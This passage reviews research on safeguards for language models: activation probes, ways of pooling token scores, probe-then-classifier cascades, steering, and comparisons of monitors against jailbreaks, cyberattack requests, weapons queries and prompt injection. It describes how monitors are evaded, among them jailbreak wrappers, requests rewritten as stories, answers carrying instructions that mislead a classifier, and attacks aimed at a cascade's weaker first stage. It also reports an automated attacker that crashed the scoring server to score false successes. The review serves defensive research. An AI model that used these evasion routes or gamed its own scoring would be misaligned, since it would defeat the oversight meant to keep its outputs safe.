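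To train the probe, developers run labelled conversations through the model, record the activations and adjust *w* and *b* until the probabilities match the labels. This can take little data. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) reports that 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts were enough to fit a probe on each of 12 models.

Developers also have to choose which layers the monitor reads. Kramár and colleagues used a layer from the middle of Gemini. Cunningham and colleagues joined the activations from every layer into one long vector, and using fewer layers let more attacks through.

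Developers can also add a question after the user's message, such as whether the message asks for dangerous biological information, and have the monitor read the activations at the end of the question. The model then gathers the relevant information in one place. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) cites evidence that this helps on unfamiliar inputs. It describes adding the question to a temporary copy of the model's stored computations, so the system needn't process the whole conversation again and the question doesn't affect the answer the user receives.

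### Combining scores over many tokens

A probe gives one score per token, but the developer needs one decision per conversation. There are four common ways to combine the scores:

- **Mean:** add up the *T* scores and divide by *T*.
- **Moving average:** update a running score, $m_t = \alpha s_t + (1-\alpha)m_{t-1}$, and use the highest value it reaches. With α = 0.5, each new token counts as much as all earlier ones together.
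- **Softmax weighting:** take an average in which some tokens count far more than others, $\sum_t e^{a_t}s_t / \sum_t e^{a_t}$. The number *aₜ* can be the token's own score or, in an attention probe, a second learned score for how relevant the token is.
- **Maximum:** use the highest single score.

An invented example, in which harmless tokens score −2 and harmful ones score 4, shows how much the choice matters. The first column of results is for a harmless text with one stray word that scores 4, and the other two are for texts with a harmful passage of 20 tokens. The softmax row uses each token's own score as *aₜ*. The fourth row gives the highest mean score of any ten consecutive tokens.

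| Method | One stray word in 10,000 tokens | Harmful passage in 10,000 tokens | Harmful passage in 1,000,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −2.00 | −1.99 | −2.00 |
| Softmax weighting | −1.77 | 0.68 | −1.95 |
| Moving average (α = 0.5) | 1.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Highest ten-token mean | −1.40 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Maximum | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |

Twenty high scores among thousands of low ones barely change the mean, so averaging misses the harmful passage. Softmax weighting detects it in the shorter text, but in a million tokens even very small weights on harmless tokens add up. Taking the maximum always detects it, but a single stray word with a high score gives the same result.

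Kramár and colleagues found the same pattern in practice. They trained probes on short prompts and tested them on prompts close to Gemini's limit of about a million tokens. They made these long prompts by placing requests for help with cyberattacks among large amounts of code. The last column shows false alarms on harmless conversations about cybersecurity.

| Probe | Long attacks missed | False alarms, long harmless prompts | False alarms, security conversations |
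|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 99.1% | 0.5% | 8.2% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.3% |
| Moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 75.4% |
| Attention, with maximum in use | 0.0% | 44.0% | 70.5% |
| Attention within ten-token windows | 3.0% | 1.2% | 11.5% |

The windowed probe takes a weighted average within each run of ten tokens and keeps the highest result, so a short passage can trigger an alarm but a single word usually can't. An ordinary attention probe trained on long prompts worked about as well, missing 1.3% of long attacks and falsely flagging 1.2% of long harmless prompts. But training on long prompts took 22 times the resources, because their activations don't fit in the chips' memory.

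Averaging sometimes works well. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) used probes to find conversations in which a bad answer could do serious damage, such as requests for medical advice. Attention, softmax and mean probes did best, probably because the stakes depend on the whole conversation. A probe that used only the last token did consistently badly. The right method therefore depends on whether the harm is likely to be in one passage or spread through the whole text.

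*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) reports that monitors based on the maximum score often flag harmless exchanges because of isolated keywords. Its probe raises an alarm only when several segments of the text support it, which improved detection at a 1% false positive rate by 35.55% over strong earlier probes. This rule could make the probe more likely to miss harm confined to one short passage.

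Probes that score an answer as the model writes it also have a labelling problem. Suppose two exchanges start identically and only one turns harmful. The labels apply to whole exchanges, so ordinary training would push the score for the shared opening towards 50%, although nothing harmful has happened yet. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by weighting each token's loss:

$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar z_{t'}/\tau}}$$

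Here *z̄ₜ* is the probe's score averaged over the last 16 tokens, and τ controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. Tokens with low scores get almost no weight, so the shared opening can keep its low score. A confident false alarm gets a large weight, which is appropriate when one alarm ends the whole answer. Averaging and weighting each reduced successful attacks, and combining them worked best. In deployment, the probe uses a moving average instead of the 16-token mean so that it stores only one number between tokens.

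### What a score costs

Cunningham and colleagues compare how much computation a probe and a small text classifier need per token. The probe reads all layers of a 27-billion-parameter model, which they assume has 46 layers with 4,096 activations each, and needs one multiplication and one addition per activation. For the classifier, they use the standard approximation of two operations per parameter.

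- Probe: 2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 operations
- Text classifier with 4 billion parameters: 2 × 4,000,000,000 = 8 billion operations
- Ratio: about 21,000 to 1

The approximation omits the part of the classifier's computation that grows with the length of the conversation, so the true gap is somewhat wider. It is wider still for a probe on a single layer. Guan, Chen and Pan (2026) estimate in *When Do Model Internals Help?* that a 4-billion-parameter text classifier needs about 760,000 times as much computation as their one-layer probe.

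A probe loses most of its compute savings if it can't reuse the guarded model's activations and the developer has to run the conversation through a second model.

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues built a monitor that falls between a probe and a separate classifier. They copied the last layer of the guarded model and retrained the copy as a classifier, which reuses the computation from all the earlier layers. They give its added computation as 4.25% of the main model's, compared with 0.1% for a simple probe, but these figures are only illustrative because the real ones would reveal confidential details of the model.

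### Cascades

A probe that costs almost nothing can check everything, which makes it a natural first stage for a cascade. In the version that Kramár and colleagues describe, the probe's score *s* is compared with two thresholds:

$$\text{verdict} = \begin{cases}\text{allow} & s \le \tau_1\\ \text{ask the text classifier} & \tau_1 < s < \tau_2\\ \text{block} & s \ge \tau_2\end{cases}$$

Moving the thresholds apart sends more cases to the more compute-intensive classifier. The team chose thresholds by minimising a weighted error in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack.

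Anthropic's cascades use only the lower threshold, so even a very high first-stage score triggers a second check. McKenzie and colleagues instead send the cases with scores nearest the median to the second stage. That works on their test sets, where half the conversations are high-stakes. In ordinary traffic, harmful requests are rare, so the median conversation would be plainly harmless and the rule would send the wrong cases to the second stage.

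Cunningham, Peng and colleagues give the cost of a cascade as

$$C = C_1 + f\,C_2$$

where *C₁* and *C₂* are the costs of the two stages and *f* is the share of harmless traffic that reaches the second. Harmful traffic is too rare to affect the total. The formula explains most of the savings that Anthropic later achieved. Set the cost of the larger text classifier at 1. In the first cascade, a smaller classifier costing about a third as much checked everything and passed on about 10%, for a total of 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43. Replacing the smaller classifier with a probe makes *C₁* almost zero. The probe passed on 5.5% of traffic, so the total fell to about 0.055, roughly an eighth of the earlier figure. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* puts the final system's cost at about 1% of the compute needed to run the model.

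A cascade can be more accurate than its more compute-intensive stage alone because the two stages make different mistakes. For example, the first stage may clear a harmless request that the text classifier would have wrongly flagged. Cunningham and colleagues found that, on attempted jailbreaks, their probe's scores agreed less with a text classifier's scores than two text classifiers' scores agreed with each other. Combining a probe with a classifier therefore helped more than combining two classifiers.

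The weakness of a cascade is that an attack the first stage misses never reaches the second. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn that an attacker may only need to fool the weaker monitor. *Before the Last Token* (2026) reports that probes using only the final token detected over 96% of plainly worded harmful requests in two standard collections, but missed many requests from a third collection once these were wrapped in known jailbreaks. A cascade that starts with such a probe would pass the missed requests straight to the model. Lowering the probe's threshold would catch more of them, but the probes were already flagging harmless requests that sounded dangerous.

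### Whether activations reveal more than text

Probes take so little compute that they would be worth using even if activations held no information beyond the text. Some researchers hope that activations do hold more. A hint or a planted instruction might change a model's answer without being mentioned in its output, and the activations could still show the influence. Activations are also available when a model writes out no reasoning for a text monitor to check, and they may reveal a disguised request that a smaller text classifier can't decode. Kramár and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Youstra and colleagues in which probes defended better than language models against requests written in cipher.

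In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) tested whether a monitor needs the activations from the original conversation. They gave four models moral questions with a hint about the answer the user preferred. When a model gave the hinted answer, the monitor had to judge whether the model would have answered differently without the hint.

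The researchers trained separate monitors on activations from the original conversation and from three altered versions. One version paraphrased the user's message. Another kept every word but put the whole conversation into a single message. The last kept the wording and format but added an instruction at the start telling the model it was looking at a finished conversation. The same model processed each altered version, but its activations were no longer the ones that had produced the answer.

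Each monitor's score is its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect monitor scores 1. Monitors trained on the original activations scored 0.96 to 0.98. Those trained on the two versions that kept the wording scored 0.95 to 0.97, and paraphrasing lowered the range to 0.87 to 0.91. The original activations gave the highest score in every setting, but by at most 0.014 over the best alternative.

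Running the model again on the exact text could therefore recover most of the useful information. The advantage was often larger on questions where paraphrasing changed how the model behaved without the hint, which are probably the harder cases. The experiment doesn't show that a text classifier would do equally well, because all the monitors used the guarded model's own activations. But Oldfield and colleagues cite recent studies in which activation-based methods did not consistently beat text-only methods. Every question in the experiment had just two possible answers, so longer tasks could give a different result.

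Monitors with similar AUROCs can also perform very differently in use. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* describes a deployed classifier with an AUROC of 0.94 that caught only 30% of harmful cases at a 1% false positive rate. The same study found that a probe trained on the last token and one trained on maximum values across tokens used almost unrelated directions in the activations. A successful probe has therefore found one pattern that separates the examples, but that pattern need not be the model's definitive representation of harm.

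### New models and unfamiliar inputs

A text classifier can guard a new model without retraining, since any model's output is text. A probe's weights are fitted to one model's activations, and the same activation values may represent something else in another model or after an update. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) measured how much updates harm probes by training them on two models, freezing the probes and then updating the models in twelve ways.

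Quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely so that the model needs fewer resources to run, lowered the probes' AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of cases. Fine-tuning lowered it that much in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the method. Across all updates, 57% of the tests of probes for personal information showed a large drop, compared with 8% for probes that separated unsafe requests from safe ones that resemble them.

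These failures were fairly easy to repair. New probes trained on the updated model recovered most of the lost accuracy, so the information was still in the activations but had moved. Duan also realigned the updated activations with the old ones without using new labels, which fixed all 111 cases that needed repair in a targeted test. The models had only 2 and 7 billion parameters, but on this evidence the need to retrain is a maintenance task that becomes a serious risk only if the developer doesn't check the probes after each update.

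Unfamiliar inputs are harder to handle because the developer may not know what to check. The mean probe tested by Kramár and colleagues missed 14% of short requests for help with cyberattacks, but 70% of the same requests inside known jailbreaks. The windowed attention probe missed only 2.4% of the requests inside those jailbreaks, but it missed 42% when another model had rewritten the requests as stories.

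Probes can also respond to words rather than meaning. McKenzie and colleagues' probe flagged a harmless question about collecting a food delivery through an emergency exit, but stopped flagging it when they removed the word "emergency". It also missed requests that described unethical plans in ethical language. As few as 32 labelled examples from the probe's intended setting improved it considerably, but developers can collect such examples only for kinds of traffic that have already appeared.

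Text monitors also have trouble with unfamiliar and very long inputs. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small language model that Kramár and colleagues prompted to act as a monitor, missed 55% of the long attacks, while the larger Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 6%. So a monitor that uses a general-purpose language model won't necessarily work on long conversations.

### Other uses of activations

Some researchers train probes on the output of a sparse autoencoder instead of on raw activations. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to represent each activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large collection. People can often interpret these features, which could make a probe's decisions easier to check. McKenzie and colleagues decided against the method because of doubts raised in other studies about its reliability for monitoring.

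Test-time steering changes a model's activations while it answers. In the simplest version, developers average the activations for each of two contrasting sets of examples, such as refusals and harmful answers, and subtract one average from the other. They add the resulting vector *v* to the model's activations *h* at a chosen strength α, so *h* becomes *h* + α*v*. The weights stay the same, and developers can adjust or remove the change at any time.

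So far, steering has given much weaker protection than training. Guan and colleagues compared three steering methods with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Averaged over three models, one well-known jailbreak succeeded 41.1% of the time without added protection, 40.7% with the simple method just described and 2.7% after preference training. The best steering method, flow-based steering, reduced the rate to 30.8%. It also raised refusals of harmless requests from 20.5% to 28.1%, about as much as preference training did. With only small amounts of carefully chosen training data, flow-based steering sometimes matched or beat preference training.

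## Comparisons of the defences under one protocol

Zou and colleagues used circuit breakers to cut the average attack success rate on Llama 3 8B to 3.8%. The best probe that Cunningham and colleagues tested at Anthropic had an attack success rate of about 1.4%. These figures don't show that the probe is the better defence, because the two teams used different harmful requests, attacks and ways of judging answers, and protected very different models. Only Anthropic's team fixed a false positive rate.

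A head-to-head test removes most of the differences in how defences are evaluated. Researchers choose one harmful task, run the same attacks against every defence, grade all results the same way and hold the false positive rate constant. If one defence then lets fewer attacks through, the most likely reason is the defence itself.

Even a careful protocol can leave the defences unequally tuned, because researchers often build one themselves, take the others off the shelf, and tune their own more. A borrowed classifier may score poorly only because it needed better instructions.

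### Bomb-making requests in 2024

In their bomb-making study of December 2024, Wang and colleagues tested retrained models and monitors on the same harmful task, which the largest later comparisons have not done. They compared seven chat models with ordinary safety training, three versions of GPT-3.5 fine-tuned on 3,725 known attacks, and six text classifiers. The models are now several generations old, and the results are mostly of historical interest.

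The attacks included a fixed list of 321 existing jailbreaks, prompts that a language model refined over repeated attempts, a prompt the researchers wrote by hand, and an automated search. Against the classifiers, the researchers also used an attack in which the guarded model's answer contains instructions meant to mislead the classifier.

For models without a classifier, the team reported the attack success rate and considered a model broken if any attack worked. For classifiers, they set the threshold to block every successful jailbreak and reported the share of harmless requests refused, with 5% as the limit. The first table gives attack success rates for some of the models.

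| Model | Known jailbreaks | Refined by a language model | Written by hand | Automated search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 0% | 0.03% | 40% | not applicable |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 2.06% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 before fine-tuning | 4.36% | 0.38% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-3.5, 11% attack data | 0% | 0% | 10% | 97% |
| GPT-3.5, 15% attack data | 0% | 0% | 50% | 51% |
| GPT-3.5, 16% attack data | 0% | 0% | 60% | 0% |

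Fine-tuning stopped the known jailbreaks and the refined prompts, which did not surprise the researchers because both resembled the training data. More attack data also helped against the automated search. The most heavily trained version resisted the search completely, but one borderline answer made the researchers suspect that a better-tuned search would succeed.

The versions trained on more attack data did worse against the hand-written prompt, with failure rates rising from 10% to 60%. These rates appear to come from only ten answers per model, so the rise may be partly due to chance. Still, every version failed, and the extra attack data did not visibly help.

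The second table covers four of the six classifiers and gives the share of harmless requests that each would have to refuse.

| Classifier | Known jailbreaks | Refined by a language model | Written by hand | Misleading instructions | Automated search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama Guard 2, full prompt | 0% | 6.45% | 18.26% | 36.52% | 23.47% |
| Fine-tuned Llama 2 13B | 0% | 0.25% | 6.08% | 65.09% | 30.56% |
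| Prompted GPT-4o | 0% | 0% | 0.24% | 100% | not tested |
| The team's own classifier | 100% | 0.12% | 0.12% | 0.12% | 0.12% |

All five borrowed classifiers handled the known jailbreaks perfectly but failed when the answer contained instructions addressed to them. GPT-4o, the most capable of the five, did best on the earlier attacks but worst on this one. The researchers concluded that a more capable classifier brings new weaknesses.

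Their own classifier also used GPT-4o, but it had to work through a checklist before giving a verdict, and the surrounding software treated any wrongly formatted answer as a sign of attack. Its 100% score on the known jailbreaks is rounded, since it missed one of the 321.

The classifier's good results elsewhere should be discounted somewhat, because the team had refined it against attacks and nobody had done this for the other classifiers. The team repeatedly improved its instructions while attacking it, and also invited the public to attack it. Participants found six working attacks in more than 3,000 attempts, and the team used these in its revisions too.

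Every defence in the study failed at least one test. However, the results can't show whether training works better than monitoring, because the two tables use different standards. A trained model failed if it gave a single harmful answer, while a classifier could wrongly refuse one harmless request in 20 and still pass.

### Probes against prompted Gemini models

In January 2026, Kramár and colleagues published a larger comparison from Google DeepMind, this time between two kinds of monitor. The task was to decide whether a prompt to Gemini 2.5 Flash was a request for help with a cyberattack. This is difficult because attackers and defenders make similar requests, such as to find the weaknesses in a piece of code. Some of the monitors were probes on Flash's activations, and the others were Gemini models (Flash-Lite, Flash and Pro) instructed to classify the prompt from its text.

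The team tested how well the monitors handled traffic unlike the training data. They trained the probes on about 3,200 examples, only 41 of which were multi-message attacks. The training data contained no prompts near Gemini's length limit, no known jailbreaks and no attacks rewritten as stories, but the test included all three. Even the ordinary short prompts in the test came from a different Google product and were all about coding.

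The researchers ranked the monitors by a weighted error that combines nine error rates. A false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack and 25 times as much as a false alarm on a harmless cybersecurity question. They set the probes' thresholds on separate validation data.

The table shows the three Gemini monitors and two of the best probes. One is the windowed probe that worked well on long prompts. The other is the evolved probe, which came from AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and builds on the versions that score well. AlphaEvolve tried about 2,500 probe designs.

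| | Flash | Pro | Flash-Lite | Windowed probe | Evolved probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **False alarms** | | | | | |
| Ordinary short prompts | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| Ordinary long prompts | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 1.7% |
| Harmless security questions | 14.1% | 6.7% | 25.5% | 6.7% | 5.4% |
| Harmless security conversations | 19.7% | 13.1% | 14.8% | 11.5% | 6.6% |
| **Missed attacks** | | | | | |
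| Short attacks | 8.6% | 16.0% | 11.4% | 8.6% | 9.7% |
| Long attacks | 6.1% | 13.4% | 55.4% | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Multi-message attacks | 13.5% | 20.9% | 27.4% | 26.3% | 32.1% |
| Known jailbreaks | 8.7% | 10.6% | 10.6% | 2.4% | 11.3% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories | 20.7% | 33.9% | 41.8% | 42.5% | 27.6% |
| **Weighted error** | 2.04% | 2.21% | 3.71% | 2.64% | 2.53% |

Flash and Pro had the lowest weighted errors. The paper's text says that one probe, a variant of the windowed design, outperformed every language model, but the probe's error in the results table is 2.50%, higher than Flash's or Pro's. The table supports the weaker claim that good probes come close to Flash and Pro and beat Flash-Lite, using a tiny fraction of the compute.

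No monitor was best on every test. Compared with Flash, the windowed probe missed half as many long attacks and about a quarter as many known jailbreaks, but twice as many multi-message attacks and stories. The probe may have compared better with Flash on known jailbreaks than on stories because many of the jailbreaks leave the harmful request mostly unchanged in the prompt, while a story replaces its wording. Its weakness on multi-message attacks may be due to the shortage of such attacks in the training data.

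Some of the rows are based on few examples. The false-alarm rates for security conversations are all multiples of about 1.64%, which fits a test set of 61 conversations. If so, Flash wrongly flagged 12 of them and the windowed probe wrongly flagged seven. The test of ordinary short prompts used more than 33,000 prompts.

### How firm the Gemini ranking is

Kramár and colleagues drew 95% intervals around the weighted errors, and many are wide. Most of the intervals overlap on the chart of error against cost, and the researchers warn readers not to rely on the apparent order.

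The intervals also measure different things for different monitors. Each probe result comes from the best of 100 training runs, chosen on validation data, and its interval estimates how much the result would change if the team trained another 100. Flash needed no training, and the team ran it once with randomness turned off, so its interval reflects only the limited number of test prompts. The probes were tested on the same prompts, but their intervals leave out this source of error. An overlap between a probe's interval and Flash's is therefore hard to interpret.

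Comparisons among the probes are firmer. The researchers resampled their training runs many times and picked the best probe of each design. The windowed probe beat the two simplest linear probes in every resample and an ordinary attention probe in more than 99.6% of them. It beat the evolved probe in 51%, about what chance would produce. The choice of design also mattered more than luck in training. In a typical run, the best design had a weighted error of 2.5%, compared with 6.4% for a probe that averages over all tokens, while picking the best of 100 runs lowered a design's error by 0.8 percentage points on average.

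The evolved probe had a small advantage on long prompts because AlphaEvolve received feedback from some of them during its search, whereas the team designed the other tests without them. The researchers doubt that this affected the results much, since the evolved design also did well with a different model on public datasets. An ordinary attention probe did just as well on those datasets, where the training and test examples were similar. The newer designs seem to help mainly when the traffic differs from the training examples.

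The weights matter as much as the intervals. In an earlier version of the analysis, a missed attack counted a fifth as much as in the later one, and the windowed probe had the lowest error, at 0.88%, compared with 0.94% for Pro and 1.32% for Flash. Flash and Pro made exactly the same mistakes under both sets of weights, because a prompted model gives a verdict with no threshold to adjust. The probe's threshold did change, and under the earlier weights it raised fewer false alarms but missed 39% of the multi-message attacks and 70% of the stories. The team changed the weights because the probes were missing so many attacks.

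The study compares probes that the team tuned to a particular balance of false alarms and missed attacks with language models whose balance depends on their instructions, so the monitors are not compared at one false positive rate. The researchers tried eight other sets of instructions, and none reduced both kinds of error. Anthropic fine-tunes its text classifiers, but the researchers did not fine-tune a Gemini model for the task. The results therefore compare trained probes with text monitors that were not trained for the task, and a trained text monitor might have done better.

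### The Gemini cascade and its attackers

The most useful result for a developer comes from the cascade, which runs Flash only on prompts with middling probe scores. At roughly one-fiftieth of the cost, the cascade already had a lower weighted error than Flash alone. The error was lowest when Flash handled about 8% of the prompts (an appendix puts the share nearer 3%). Sending more prompts to Flash beyond that point raised the error, because Flash's wrong answers began to replace correct ones from the probe.

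Using the larger Pro model as the second stage did not help. Flash gave better results at every cost, even though the team did not count the cost of Pro's reasoning tokens.

The intervals for the cascade and for Flash overlap, so the cost saving is much better established than the accuracy gain. The researchers also chose the best operating point by comparing test results at different thresholds. They argue that this does little harm when there is only one setting to choose. But a developer has to fix the thresholds before seeing the traffic, and the share of prompts that reach Flash will depend on what users send.

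The results against deliberate attackers were poor. The team began with an attacking model that had ten turns to get each request through. After every turn, it received feedback on whether its prompt had passed the monitor and whether Gemini had given a harmful answer. They ran this on 100 requests, 20 times each, and the feedback did not help, as ten independent first attempts succeeded more often than ten attempts with feedback.

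The team therefore settled on rewriting each request once as a story. Using AlphaEvolve to improve the attacker's instructions raised the attack success rate from 20% to 26%. A rewritten prompt counted as a success only if it passed the monitor and drew an answer at least as harmful as one from a version of Gemini without safety training. This prevented the attacker from succeeding by making the request harmless. The software initially counted a missing response as a successful attack, and AlphaEvolve found that very long prompts could trigger this error by crashing the server. The team then corrected the scoring.

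The story rewrites are the hardest category in the table for every Gemini monitor except Flash-Lite, and Flash missed a fifth of them. Kramár and colleagues conclude that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. An attacker that gains nothing from feedback is weak, so these rates are probably closer to a minimum than to what a skilled person could achieve.

### Probes against trained text classifiers

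Anthropic's study, published the same month, was a harder test because it compared the probe with text classifiers that the company had fine-tuned for the task. Cunningham and colleagues assembled about 7,000 exchanges in which human testers tried to obtain information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They included only testers whose exchanges had never been used to train classifiers.

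The probe read every layer of Claude Sonnet 4. One of the text classifiers was a fine-tuned version of Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's small model, and the other came from an internal model about a third of that size. All three monitors could see the request and the answer, and the team set each one to flag 0.1% of WildChat conversations. This comparison comes closer than the Gemini study to varying only the monitor.

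The probe let fewer attacks succeed than the smaller classifier did and almost matched Haiku, while using a negligible amount of computation. Its training labels were scores from a larger text classifier, a fine-tuned Sonnet 4, but ordinary labels worked about as well. Training on more than a quarter of the available exchanges did not improve it.

The monitors were matched at a 0.1% false positive rate on WildChat, where most conversations have nothing to do with science. On harmless scientific requests, the probe raised more false alarms than the text classifiers did. Matching the monitors on those requests would have meant raising the probe's threshold, and it would then have missed more attacks.

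Three features of the test may make the results look better than they would be in deployment. The team cut exchanges to 20,000 tokens, which excluded the very long inputs on which Gemini's probes performed badly. They counted an attack as stopped if the monitor flagged it at any point, even after part of a harmful answer had appeared, and they acknowledge that this may understate attack success. The attacks were also fixed in advance, so nobody had designed them to fool this probe. If the testers were working against text classifiers, as in Anthropic's earlier programmes, their successful attacks would be ones that text classifiers tend to miss, which would favour the probe.

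Combining monitors gave the best results. The team tested each pair by taking a weighted average of the two monitors' scores. The probe and Haiku together did substantially better than either alone, while the two text classifiers together gained only a little, even though that pair uses about a third more computation.

The probe's scores agree less with Haiku's than the smaller text classifier's do. All the monitors were trained on much the same data, so the difference probably comes from the probe reading activations instead of text. The benefit of combining monitors depends on how much their mistakes overlap. If two monitors miss the same 4% of attacks, combining them catches no more attacks than using one. If each misses 4% but their mistakes are independent, only 0.16% of attacks get past both. Real monitors fall between these cases.

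The comparison slightly favours the combinations, because the team chose each pair's weights to minimise attack success on the test set, while a single monitor had no such setting. The bias is probably small for the pair of the probe and Haiku, since equal weights did almost as well as the best ones.

The researchers then used the probe to choose which exchanges to send to Haiku. On the same attacks, this cascade was more robust than having Haiku check every exchange, and it used one-hundredth of the computation. Google DeepMind found the same pattern in a cascade with a different model, a different kind of harm and an untrained text monitor, so the two studies together are more convincing than either alone.

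### Four systems and live attackers

Anthropic also tested complete systems by offering people rewards of up to $35,000 for breaking them. In the table below, a break is a strategy that got a system to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions in at least half the detail of an unguarded model. Compute is relative to the oldest system.

| System | Guarded model | Compute | Queries | Breaks | Breaks per 1,000 queries | Refusals in real traffic |
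|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | Claude Opus 4 | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and text classifier | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

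The last system needed about one-fortieth of the exchange classifier's compute and had the lowest rate of breaks. The compute saving is far too large to be explained by details of the test. Not all of it came from cascades and probes, since just replacing the exchange classifier with a newer, better-optimised model cut the compute to a third.

The difference in robustness is much less certain. The counts are small and might differ by chance. Each row also describes a monitor and a guarded model together, and the guarded model changed twice. Cunningham and colleagues argue that moving from Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4 mattered little, because earlier work had found that robustness depends largely on the classifier. That argument is weaker for the last row. The probe reads the guarded model's activations, so changing the model also changes the monitor.

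The rules also changed for the last two systems. The company replaced four of the eight questions, showed testers sample questions with the marking scheme, stopped charging their queries against a fixed credit and shifted the rewards towards attacks that answered more questions. Better guidance may have made testers more efficient, which would make the newer systems look less robust. The new questions could have made the task easier or harder. The top two rows share one set of rules and the bottom two share another, so comparisons within each pair are more reliable than comparisons between the pairs.

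The systems also had different false positive rates in service. The final system refused slightly more real traffic than the two before it, which may explain some of its extra robustness. The team measured these refusal rates on different models' traffic, and for the final system it used a trial from December 2025 to January 2026 in which the monitor scored live conversations without blocking them.

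The number of breaks does not show how serious each one was. Four of the 13 breaks in the oldest system got it to answer all eight questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give, and testers estimated that these took 27 hours on average to find. One break in the exchange classifier met the same standard and took 100 hours to find. Testers in the reward programme found no such attack on either cascade, but experts outside it found universal jailbreaks for the cascade of text classifiers, using substantial effort and automated tools. A reward programme can therefore miss attacks that better-equipped people would find. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one break, which took 30 hours to discover.

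An attack can also make the model's answers less accurate. The team used GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, to test two strategies of the kind that had defeated the oldest system. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of the questions correctly, but only 49% under one strategy and 32.3% under the other. A monitor that forces attackers to use such strategies therefore reduces what they gain even when they succeed. But the gap between the two strategies worried the researchers, because it suggests that attackers could find others that reduce accuracy less.

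### Fine-tuning beside filters and warnings

The 2026 comparisons of jailbreak defences leave out adversarial training, but an earlier Google DeepMind comparison on prompt injection included it. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports tests on Gemini 2.0 of eight defences that did not change the model's weights. Some were filters, and others changed the prompt, for example by warning the model about untrusted material. The researchers tested each defence against fixed attacks and against attacks that adapted to it. They also evaluated Gemini 2.5, which the company had adversarially fine-tuned.

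Fine-tuning cut the success rate of fixed attacks from 92% to 18%, but adaptive attacks on the fine-tuned model succeeded up to 94.6% of the time. A developer who saw only the first result would have thought the problem mostly solved. The gap is also a reason to be cautious about results on Anthropic's 7,000 exchanges and the 321 bomb-making jailbreaks, since both sets were fixed in advance.

Fine-tuning worked better when combined with another defence. With a warning added to the prompt, attack success was 6.2% in one of the tests. A warning adds a few words to the input and needs no second model, so a developer who has already fine-tuned a model loses very little by including one.

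*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* tests all three kinds of defence, but not on one model at one false positive rate, so its results don't give a fair ranking. The researchers applied the filters and prompts to Gemini 2.0 and the fine-tuning to Gemini 2.5, which differs from 2.0 in many other ways. They tested a detector based on internal activations only in a separate experiment with Gemma 2, one of Google's smaller open models. They also did not study the precision of the best filter, so a developer can't tell how many of its alarms would be false.

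### The defence missing from the largest comparisons

Neither of the two large studies from January 2026 includes an adversarially trained model. In most of Kramár and colleagues' tests, the score depends only on whether the monitor flags the prompt, so the guarded model's own refusals would not affect it. Cunningham and colleagues count an attack as successful only if it produces a harmful answer, so a more resistant model would have lowered their attack success rates. But they changed the guarded model only because newer ones had come out, and they never compared two versions of one model with different safety training.

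There is therefore good evidence on which monitor to choose, but little on whether to spend the next month of work on a monitor or on retraining. A direct test would take one model with and without adversarial training, attach the same monitors to both versions, and compare every combination at the same total refusal rate. That total has to include both the model's refusals and the monitor's, because a user with a harmless question gets no answer either way. Wang and colleagues had most of what this test needs in 2024, but most of their classifier tests used the ordinary GPT-3.5 rather than the versions they had fine-tuned.

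## Tests by attackers who adapt to the defence

Fixed and adaptive attacks often produce results as far apart as they did on Google's fine-tuned Gemini, because the two kinds of test measure different things.

### What a fixed list leaves out

In a static test, researchers try a list of attacks *L* on a set of harmful requests *X* and report the average result. In an adaptive test, they count the requests for which the attacker finds at least one attack that works:

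$$\text{static}=\frac{1}{|X|\,|L|}\sum_{x\in X}\sum_{a\in L}s(a,x)\qquad \text{adaptive}=\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\max_{a\in A}s(a,x)$$

Here *s(a, x)* is 1 if attack *a* obtains a harmful answer to request *x* and 0 if it fails, and *A* is the set of attacks the attacker can try. Finding the maximum is the same kind of search as the inner problem in adversarial training, except that the attacker does it, after the developer has finished training.

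Suppose a defence stops 995 of the 1,000 possible attacks on a request, including all 50 on a published list. A static test using that list gives an attack success rate of 0%. An adaptive attacker who can find any of the other five attacks will succeed, so the adaptive success rate is 100%.

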